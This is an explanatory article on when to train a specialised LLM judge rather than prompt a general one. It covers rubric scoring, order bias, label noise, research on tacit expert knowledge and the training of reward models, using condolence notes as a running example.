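# When to train a specialised judge instead of prompting a general one, for quality that cannot be fully put into words

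## What prompted and trained judges are, and how they are scored

Language models now do much of the grading that people used to do, such as marking essays, rating research ideas and scoring other language models' answers. A model that scores an output, or picks the better of two, is called a judge. Developers can make a judge by prompting a general model with instructions, or by training a model on work that people have already graded. The choice is hardest where quality is tacit, meaning that experts recognise it more reliably than they can describe it.

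Take two condolence notes, each eighteen words long, as an example. The first reads: "Your father taught me to sharpen a chisel. I did it again this morning and thought of him." The second reads: "Your father was a remarkable man whose kindness touched everyone who knew him. He will be deeply missed." Most people would rather receive the first. The obvious rule, that a good note contains something particular about the dead man, is not enough to explain why, because "Your father was six foot one. He will be deeply missed" follows that rule and is worse than either note.

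### Two kinds of judge

A prompted judge is a general model, such as GPT or Claude, that gets its instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). A trained judge is a model whose weights a developer has adjusted using labels, which are recorded human judgements of single outputs or of pairs. For example, a developer who prompts a model to judge condolence notes has to describe a good note, while one who trains a judge collects pairs of notes and records which note people prefer in each pair, but doesn't have to ask why.

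A scalar judge is a trained judge that returns only a number. A generative judge writes reasoning or a critique before its verdict, as prompted judges often do.

A reward model is any judge whose scores are used to train another model. It is usually a scalar judge, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes as a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. A prompted judge can also be a reward model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on scores from GPT-4o-mini, a general model that they had only prompted.

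### The rubric score

What Gunjal and colleagues put in the prompt was a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. The judge decides for each criterion whether the output meets it (1) or not (0), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = (sum of weight × criterion met) / (sum of weights)

Here is a three-criterion rubric for the condolence notes, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

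| Criterion | Weight | Chisel note | "Remarkable man" note | "Six foot one" note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the writer is sorry or will miss him | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains something particular about him | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has fewer than thirty words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

The rubric ranks the notes in the wrong order. The weights are partly responsible, since giving the second criterion more weight would put the chisel note above the "remarkable man" note. But the third note would score 1.00 with any positive weights because it meets every criterion, so the rubric must lack a criterion that covers what is wrong with it.

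The formula is standard. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses it with weights that human annotators chose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) allows negative weights for faults, and points out that an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones, as the "remarkable man" note does. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question. "Essential" criteria counted 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3.

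Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10, instead of using a weighted sum. Training on these marks gave the best results overall. On a set of medical conversations, it beat training on marks a judge gave without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. Fixed weights are easier to inspect, but they could be brittle in these experiments.

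### One output or two

A judge that scores outputs one at a time needs one call per output, while a judge that compares them needs one call per pair. Six answers to a question therefore take 15 comparisons, or 30 if every pair is judged twice. The advantage of comparing is that nobody has to define what a score of 7 means.

Scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs often give different results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with both methods. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability. They agreed on 42% when all the answers came from one model and so were close in quality, which was the highest agreement in that condition among the models whose results the paper lists.

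Part of the reason is that a comparison makes the judge pick a winner even when neither answer is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small models as judges on 29 questions. When they scored each answer separately, the two answers' scores differed on average by 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. When they had to compare the answers, they still picked winners, and on many questions the winner changed from run to run. Comparisons also seem easier to game. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features a judge is biased towards swayed comparisons more than single scores.

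The order in which the two outputs appear can also affect the verdict. A judge that picks the first answer both before and after a swap is choosing by position. A proper test therefore shows every pair in both orders and counts the judge as right only if it picks the better output both times. This lowers the score that guessing can earn. A judge that guesses independently in each order is right both times only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time (it is wrong both times in another 25%, and contradicts itself in the remaining half). A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0% on the two-order test, 50% on a shuffled one-order test, and 100% on a one-order test that always shows the better answer first. An established bias benchmark had this last problem, so Lukassen and colleagues had to shuffle its data.

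Order effects have shrunk a great deal in general-purpose prompted judges. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the options than when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two models from 2024. They also tested eight models built to return a probability for each option, most of them language models fine-tuned for the purpose. All eight still showed the effect, at up to 24 in 100. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders removes it, but requires running the judge twice.

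How consistent a judge is also depends on the outputs it compares. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of the same article that were nearly the same length and close to paraphrases of each other. When the judges could not call a tie, they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was swapped, usually favouring whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. These judges are mostly older than the ones Lukassen and colleagues tested, which may explain some of the difference. Letting the judges answer "equal" and making them go through the criteria one at a time cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

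Judges also tend to be less accurate on pairs where swapping the order changes their verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict survived the swap, and on 47% to 51% of the rest, which is about chance. Sending the same prompt twice does not test for order bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined 21 prompted judges, and the one with the strongest order bias (one position won about 69% of the time) repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly.

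### Agreement with people, and what label noise does to it

Judges are usually scored by agreement, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the human label. A trained judge must be scored on a held-out set, which consists of labelled examples that were not used in training.

Human labels are noisy, and noise changes what the measure means. Suppose there are two possible verdicts on each pair, and that one of them is the consensus, the verdict a very large panel would settle on. A single label matches the consensus with probability q, and the judge matches it with probability a. Judge and label agree if both match the consensus, which has probability aq. They also agree if both miss it, since with only two verdicts there is only one way to miss. That has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). So:

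measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Putting a second, equally good rater in the judge's place gives the rate at which two raters agree:

rater agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For example, Feng and colleagues quote 66% agreement between annotators for AlpacaFarm, a well-known set of human preferences between chatbot answers. If q is the chance that an annotator matches the consensus, solving q² + (1 − q)² = 0.66 gives q ≈ 0.78. A perfect judge would therefore score only 78% on those labels, and a judge that matches the consensus 85% of the time would score 0.85 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.22 ≈ 70%. Someone who saw only the 70% would probably think this a poor judge, even though it matches the consensus more often than the individual annotators do.

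Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the consensus, the judge's mistakes are independent of the label's mistakes. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the same assumption when it corrects accuracy figures for imperfect labels, and so does *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). The assumption can fail in at least two ways. First, a trained judge may learn its raters' habits, such as a preference for long answers, and so agree with them more often than the formula allows. Second, some pairs are harder than others. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs and choose at random on the other half, they agree 75% of the time. The formula then puts the ceiling for a perfect judge at 85%, but the true ceiling is 75%. The 78% above is therefore best read as an upper limit.

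A judge's score also depends on whose labels it is compared with. Many studies measure how often the judge agrees with the majority or median of several raters, then compare that with how often single raters agree with each other. This comparison favours the judge, because pooling ratings removes noise. With the numbers above, a judge exactly as good as one rater would agree with the majority of three others 71% of the time, and would seem to beat the human figure of 66%.

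*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sets a fair human baseline by scoring each human rater against the rest of the panel. On code summaries, commit messages and code readability, the best judges from earlier studies all fell below this baseline overall, and three frontier models from 2026 brought no consistent improvement. A judge's agreement score can also depend heavily on how the human reference is defined. One judge cited in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%.

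Some judges are nearly as accurate as people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge agreed with single annotators 86.7% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. The formulas give an accuracy of about 92% for the judge and 94% for a person. That gap is too small to mean much with only 90 comparisons between people.

### How well prompted judges match people

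How closely prompted judges agree with people varies widely by task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tests 11 prompted models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-judged items. For categorical labels such as yes or no, it uses Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. GPT-4o, the best model on average, scored 0.84 on whether answers follow instructions and −0.24 on the safety of conversations, with a mean of 0.28. On graded scales, every model's ratings were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, though they call this speculative. All the models correlated poorly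 with human ratings of how engaging a text is.

Those models are old now, and newer ones are better judges, but mostly of correctness. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which chatbot answer experts preferred, two years of better models hardly changed agreement. GPT-4o got 0.45, GPT-5.4 got 0.46, and no judge passed 0.51. Label noise probably explains some of this, since disagreement among raters limits how high any judge can score.

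(The raw percentages look much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the kappa of 0.51, matched 85% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench. Chance alone does not explain that gap, because with two equally common verdicts 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest presumably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.)

Spelling out a general criterion in more detail seems to help a prompted judge little. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human ones at 0.414 with a prompt for just a quality score, at 0.468 with the criterion named, and at 0.469 with a definition and a description of each score added. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, rubrics written for each question improved judges of every size, and the small ones most. So detail seems to help when it gives the model information about the task that it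 did not already have.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the most systematic recent test of such choices. It combined each of ten models with three prompt lengths and, for ratings of how positive or toxic a sentence is, four rating scales. On average, the judges' ratings were within 0.11 points of the human mean on a 7-point scale. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mostly because of a scale from −3 to 3 on which zero reads as "neutral".

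In a second task the judges had the correct answer to a hard exam question in front of them and had to say whether another model's answer matched it. They were right 96.5% of the time. Longer prompts barely changed that but made the judges stricter: the share of their mistakes that consisted in passing a wrong answer fell from 81% to 52%. (The correct verdicts came partly from the judges' own majority vote, so the 96.5% is probably a little generous.)

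The choice of model mattered most, and no model was consistently best. Swapping one model for another changed 4.1% of the verdicts over all 600 questions, but 36.5% on the 47 questions where the judges were most divided. Those 47 questions are the closest this experiment comes to testing quality that cannot be fully put into words.

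## Why experts cannot write down everything they judge by

The three-criterion rubric for condolence notes gave its top score to the worst note. The obvious response is to write a better rubric, but there is an argument that this can only go so far. It has three premises:

1. Experts judge partly by cues that they cannot report.
2. A rubric contains only what its author can report.
3. A judge that follows a rubric uses only what is in it.

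If all three are true, a judge that follows a rubric misses part of what experts respond to. This matters only if the unreported cues are related to quality, which people who make the argument tend to take for granted.

### Whether people know what they judge by

The usual source for the first premise is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a face we know from a thousand others but usually can't say how. Polanyi knew that the police had partly got round this by letting witnesses choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But the witnesses still had to match the pictures to what they remembered, and they couldn't explain how they did that. Similarly, people can choose between two condolence notes without describing what they are looking for.

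In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people can report what influenced them. In one study, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon". This doubled how often they later gave a related answer, from 10% to 20%, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Nearly all of them could recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand.

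These studies have had critics for decades. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though their own guesses about what would influence people were mostly wrong too). Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the review of earlier research was selective and that cues about what was expected of participants could explain the new data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection should only be expected to reveal the process. That may defend introspection, but it doesn't help with writing a rubric, which requires knowing what causes the verdicts.

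For rubrics, the bigger problem with the stocking study is that a stocking's position has nothing to do with its quality. Judgments made with a rubric that left position out would be better than the shoppers' own. So the study is evidence that people don't report everything that influences their judgments, but not that the unreported influences include expertise.

Wilson and Schooler (1991) came closer to testing expertise in *Thinking Too Much*. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who gave no reasons. Wilson and Schooler argue that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words,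 and then change their ratings to fit.

This suggests that the students' first impressions contained something valid that they couldn't put into words. But the students were novices, and the trained tasters they were compared with had scored named characteristics such as sweetness and aroma, so the standard itself came from something like a rubric.

The jam study is small, and later work suggests that the harm from giving reasons depends on the task. In *When Does Explicit Reasoning Impair Decision Making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. A related finding is that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. When Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated an experiment on this in many laboratories for their *Registered Replication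 Report*, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points if people wrote the description just before the line-up, but by only 4 if they wrote it 20 minutes earlier.

The best evidence against the first premise is in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants also reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices could estimate them, so they weren't just inferring the weights from what they had chosen.

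People were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 40% seem to have used a weighted sum, as rubrics do, while the rest took shortcuts such as looking at a single attribute. The experiment is good evidence that people can say how much each attribute on a list matters to them, but it gave everyone the list, so it doesn't test whether they could have written it.

### How rubrics fall short

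The simplest fault in a rubric is a missing criterion. The rubric for condolence notes, for example, has no criterion for whether the detail in a note shows what the dead man meant to the writer. Omissions like this are common. In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled the faults in 85 rubrics from five sources. They found that 47% of the human-written rubrics and 37% of those generated by language models lacked a criterion for at least one expected requirement. But the experts could say what was missing, so the gaps were mostly oversights rather than signs of tacit knowledge.

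If the condolence rubric's author adds the missing criterion with a weight above 3, the chisel note ranks first. But the "six foot one" note still scores higher than the "remarkable man" note under any positive weights, because it meets all the same criteria and also contains something particular. Whether a detail improves or spoils a note depends on whether it is relevant. A weighted sum of separate criteria cannot express this kind of interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another.

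The philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no list of plain features can guarantee that a work of art has a quality such as power, though some features can rule it out. Regular metre and rhyme, for example, can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. Sibley's claim is about logical guarantees, so a list of features could still predict readers' judgements quite well.

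A rubric can also get the importance of its criteria wrong without anyone noticing. Qi and colleagues found redundant criteria in about a quarter of rubrics, whether people or models had written them. If two criteria check the same requirement, that requirement counts twice. A weighted sum also lets an output make up for failing one criterion by passing others, which shouldn't be possible for some requirements. One practitioner interviewed for *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) said that an output can fail some criteria without much harm but "must absolutely pass" others.

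Another fault is relying on a threshold that only examples can set. The author could add a penalty for irrelevant details to the condolence rubric, but the judge would still have to know which details are irrelevant. "Your father was six foot one, and every Christmas he hit his head on our kitchen door" contains the same measurement as the bad note, but here it is relevant. A definition that covered every such case would be very long, while a few dozen judged notes might convey the idea well enough.

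Even when two people share a criterion, they can mean different things by it. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, two people checking lists of names extracted from tweets both wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that "Nike" should not be extracted from "#Nike", and the other meant that it should be extracted without the symbol. The same code checked both criteria, but its results matched only the second person's grades. Rubrics often leave terms open like this. Qi and colleagues found subjective terms with nothing to anchor them in 53% of human-written rubrics and 87% of generated ones.

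Language models have the same trouble with criteria that they can name. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked five models to write their own criteria for four kinds of text, and most of these matched the human criteria. But when the models scored texts on the human criteria, their scores correlated with people's at 0.8 to 0.9 for conversations and instruction-following, about 0.5 for news summaries, and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. On coherence, which all four datasets include, the models' scores were close to people's for conversations but far from them for summaries. The models are old (the best was GPT-4o), so the correlations are probably higher for current models.

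Finally, some criteria occur to experts only while they are grading. Hardly anyone would think to ban irrelevant measurements from condolence notes before reading one that contained them. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for the tweet task, which involved grading outputs as good or bad. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns.

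Nine people doing one task is not much evidence, but criteria for extracting names from tweets are easy to write, so drift is probably at least as common where quality is hard to put into words. D. Royce Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) describes something similar in university marking. Markers find work that is excellent overall but does not do especially well on the set criteria, and they notice qualities that matter for one essay but that nobody had listed. Sadler doubts that longer lists would help, because the possible criteria are numerous and overlap.

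Criteria drift suggests that experts cannot write down all their criteria in advance, but it does not show that they never can. The practitioners could state their new criteria once they had seen the outputs that prompted them. An author who keeps grading outputs and revising the criteria can therefore add those that were missing or emerged late, at least until a new model starts failing in new ways. Thresholds and interactions between criteria are harder to add, because each exception needs its own clause.

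It is also unclear how much of the disagreement between judges and humans these faults explain. On two sets of generated rubrics, Qi and colleagues found an average of 3.66 faults where the judge disagreed with human preferences and 3.15 where it agreed. The correlation between faults and disagreement was only 0.16, so most of the disagreement must have other causes, such as the judge itself.

### Whether a judge uses only its rubric

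The third premise is the weakest. A prompted judge has already learned a good deal about what people like, and it can still use this when given a rubric. That may be why Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge received the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, so it could also consider things the rubric didn't mention.

Some judges barely use the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians and had a model reverse the meaning of each criterion. A judge that follows its criterion should then reverse its verdict. Their judge reversed its verdict in only 17% of cases for answers from one model and 32% for answers from another. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in 38% of 493 cases.

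The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some test items may have been faulty despite manual checks. A current frontier model would presumably do much better. Still, a prompted judge can draw on knowledge that its rubric leaves out. But the rubric's author can't add that unwritten knowledge to the model, or correct it where the model's taste differs from the experts'.

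### Formulas fitted to experts' judgements

Even if experts can't write down how they judge, somebody else may be able to work it out from their verdicts. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970) showed how in *Man Versus Model of Man*. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had looked at 861 patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights that best predicted that psychologist's own judgements:

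predicted judgement = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₁ × score₁₁

Goldberg did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to set the formulas' weights. Yet their predictions had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' own judgements.

This is possible because each judgement can be treated as the formula's prediction plus a remainder. The remainder includes any skill that the formula can't express, but also inconsistency, such as the effects of tiredness or of the previous case. Removing the remainder made the judgements slightly better, which suggests that the inconsistency did more harm than the skill did good.

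Robyn Dawes (1979) collected more results of this kind in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The table gives correlations with the real outcome for two of the tasks. The random weights all had the right sign.

| Task | Human judges | Formula fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
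| How faculty will later rate graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The weights hardly mattered in the first task, and in the second even random weights beat those fitted to the judges. So if a rubric has the right criteria, and each always counts in the same direction, its author probably needn't worry much about the exact weights.

How far does this undermine the case for tacit knowledge? Goldberg's psychologists saw only the 11 scores that went into the formulas. They had no other cues to use, so the study could not have detected a missing criterion. The graduate admissions committee did have other cues. It read whole applications, while the formula used only test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's college, and the formula still did better. (The comparison is a little unfair to the committee. Only students it had admitted received later ratings, and correlations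 shrink when the people a judge rated lowest are missing.)

But these formulas all start from numbers. Dawes thought that experts are good at choosing variables and coding them as numbers, but bad at combining them. When experts judge prose, most of the work is coding. A grade average is already a number, but someone has to read a condolence note to decide whether a detail is beside the point.

Goldberg and Dawes could check judgements against a diagnosis or a later rating. But when the experts' preference is itself the standard, a formula can't beat the experts as a group, though it might match their consensus more often than any one expert does, because it is consistent.

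### How much a short list recovers

Language models can now do the coding needed to test Goldberg's idea on text. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of texts that people have already judged. A model proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts people's choices, and keeps the best few, usually five. A judge then labels new pairs with these principles in its prompt.

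On AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4o agreed with people on 68.5% of new pairs when it used the principles and 72.6% when it used a general prompt without them. The gap is small for tests of 65 pairs. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the principles made the model ignore distinctions it would otherwise have noticed.

They also reversed all the labels, so that the model's existing preferences wouldn't help. The principles then raised agreement from 27% to 66%, so a list written from 65 examples clearly can convey something. However, reversing the general judge's verdicts gave 72%. Writing the principles from 324 examples instead of 65 gave only 61%.

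The lists also varied between runs. In three of six runs on the original labels, the principles favoured long or redundant answers, while one list included a principle favouring concise answers. Findeis and colleagues point out that quite different lists can fit the same labels equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that the annotators used those principles.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much a list leaves out. They analysed seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, they trained a small network to describe the difference between two answers using 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A language model then named each feature, for example "uses emojis", by looking at pairs where that feature was strongly active.

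They predicted people's choices from the features and compared these predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same kind of data. The features averaged an AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The features therefore recovered about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

Part of the missing third was lost before anyone tried to name a feature. The features come from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the answers, and they kept 84% of the predictive signal in those. This implies that the embeddings had only about 80% of the reward model's signal, so more than half of the loss came before naming. Longer lists of features added very little accuracy. However, the predictions used the features' numerical values, which a short name only approximates, so a judge that had only the names would probably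 recover less than two thirds of the signal. The data were also mostly ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers, and the share recovered could well be lower for experts judging fiction or research.

The same work offers some support for people's explanations of their choices. For 5,000 pairs of answers in one dataset, annotators had written why they preferred one. A language model matched 60% of the explanations to at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. So annotators tend to mention real differences between the answers, but those differences may not have decided their choices, since a feature can be active without affecting the verdict.

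Naming a feature can also leave out when it matters. In one dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the likely reason was that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Most of the annotators were in the political centre or on the left, so they were unlikely to be objecting to sustainability itself. A rubric that penalised every mention of sustainability would be wrong for questions where it was relevant. A judge trained on those labels could make the same mistake, and its developers would find it harder to notice without a written criterion to read.

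## How a judge is trained from labelled examples

The reward model that Movva and colleagues used for comparison predicted people's choices better than a list of 32 features did, without anyone having to specify what it should look for. Building a judge like this takes five steps: the developer chooses who labels the examples and in what form, cleans the labels, splits the data, trains the model, and tests it against human verdicts that were not used in training.

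### Choosing and cleaning the labels

A trained judge learns to match the preferences of whoever labelled its examples, so a developer who wants it to judge as experts do needs labels from experts, or a proxy such as a paper's citation count. Most labels are either comparisons, such as a preference for one condolence note over another, or grades, such as 4 out of 5. A developer can turn two notes' grades into a comparison unless the grades are equal, but can't turn comparisons into grades.

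Labellers often disagree at first. Wolfe, in *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation*, recommends that they meet to discuss their disagreements, write the results into guidelines, and keep measuring agreement afterwards. But when the quality is tacit, if labellers follow guidelines to reward particular details, their labels will partly reflect the guidelines rather than their own judgement. The judge will then learn criteria that could have been written in a rubric.

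Collecting several labels per pair also reduces noise. If a single label matches the consensus 78% of the time, as in the AlpacaFarm example, the majority of three independent labels matches it about 88% of the time, but costs three times as much. Weighting labels by how reliable they appear seems to work less well. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) weighted the comparisons in six preference datasets by signs of reliability, such as the rater's English or fatigue. This made no measurable difference to how well people's choices could be predicted on four of the datasets, and made predictions worse on the other two.

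A stricter method is blind re-grading, in which a second grader marks each example without seeing its label and the developer keeps only the examples where the new grade matches the label. This removes mislabelled examples but also borderline ones, so a test set filtered this way will be easier than real use.

### Splitting the data

Suppose one person wrote twenty of the condolence notes, with ten in the training data and ten in the held-out set. The judge can then do well on the test by recognising that writer's style. To prevent this, the developer keeps all work that shares an author, source or question on the same side of the split. For example, the training data of *SeekJudge* (2026), a judge of AI agents that operate computers, shares no task goal with any benchmark used to test it.

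*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can give inflated scores to a model whose training data came from a model related to the judge, such as an earlier version of it. Developers therefore need to know which models wrote the outputs and labels used to train both the judge and the model it scores.

Choosing between several versions of a judge requires a third set of labelled examples, because the version that scores best will partly be the one that happened to suit the examples used to compare them. This applies to prompts as well as to training. *SeekJudge* used about 20 human-labelled cases to search for its criteria prompt and kept the benchmark answers out of the search.

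### Scalar judges and the Bradley–Terry loss

A scalar judge starts as an ordinary language model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, Llama-3.3-70B reads a question and an answer, and an added layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Before training, this number means nothing. Comparisons give it a meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

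predicted preference = σ(score of preferred − score of rejected)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any difference into a probability. (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that this is a special case of a broader model, in which each output has a range of possible scores.) The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

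loss = −log σ(score of preferred − score of rejected)

Suppose the judge gives the chisel note 1.2 and the "remarkable man" note 0.4, and the chisel note is labelled as the one the reader preferred. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of that preference is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the label is reversed, the predicted probability of the labelled preference is only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17.

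Training then changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the judge gave the recorded winner. That quantity is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the reversed one, so here a wrong label changes the gap more than twice as much as a right one. Random errors still do limited harm if there are enough labels. If 78% of readers' labels favour the chisel note, the loss is smallest when the predicted preference is 0.78, which means a gap of about 1.27. Random noise therefore shrinks the gaps between scores without reversing them, but the judge learns systematic errors as if they were real preferences.

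A scalar judge can learn interactions between criteria that a weighted sum can't express, if the labels contain enough cases of them. It can't learn from comparisons alone whether a note is good in absolute terms, because adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. It also can't represent circular preferences, where readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Regression on graded scores

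A regression judge can have the same design but learns from grades. Its usual loss is the squared difference between its score and the human one, so a judge that predicts 3.2 for a note graded 4 has a loss of 0.8² = 0.64. Its scores are on the graders' scale, but this only works well if the graders use that scale in the same way. If one reader gives a 3 where another gives a 4, the judge will learn to predict something in between. Comparisons avoid this problem, since a strict reader and a generous one can still prefer the same note.

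The evidence on whether grades or comparisons work better is mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had both for the same answers. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a judge picks the better answer, its best regression judge scored 92.7 and its best Bradley–Terry judge 93.0. Training first with regression and then with the Bradley–Terry loss gave 93.7, so the two kinds of label seem to contain somewhat different information. But *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same two datasets with many different base models and found that regression did much better.

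One likely reason is that a plain comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. The Bradley–Terry judges that did well in *HelpSteer2-Preference* were trained with a version of the loss that gives strong preferences more weight. With the plain loss, further training lowered the regression judge's score to 91.5.

### Judges that learn to write critiques

A generative judge needs critiques to learn from, and these are expensive to collect from people. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model write them. They trained SFR-Judge, a family of three judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on datasets labelled with verdicts from people or models. For each case, a teacher model (Llama-3.1-70B) wrote 20 evaluations, each with a critique and a verdict. Evaluations whose verdict matched the label served as good examples, and the rest served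 as bad ones.

This produced 680,000 training pairs of three kinds:

- Critique pairs (70%) set a good evaluation against a bad one.
- Verdict pairs (15%) are the same with the critiques removed, so that training concentrates on the few words that give the verdict.
- Deduction pairs (15%) reverse the task. The judge sees an evaluation and has to reconstruct the answer that it was about. The real answer is the good example, and a weaker model's attempt is the bad one.

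Wang and colleagues trained the judges with direct preference optimisation. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, but a text's score depends on how much more likely the judge is to write it than the original model was. They also added a loss for imitating the good examples.

The smallest judge averaged 80.9% on seven pairwise comparison tests, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from and 76.8% for GPT-4o. Training it only to imitate good examples, without showing it bad ones, gave 73.2%. The average fell to 76.3% without the verdict pairs, but only to 80.3% without the deduction pairs. Training directly on verdicts therefore helped substantially, even for a judge that writes critiques.

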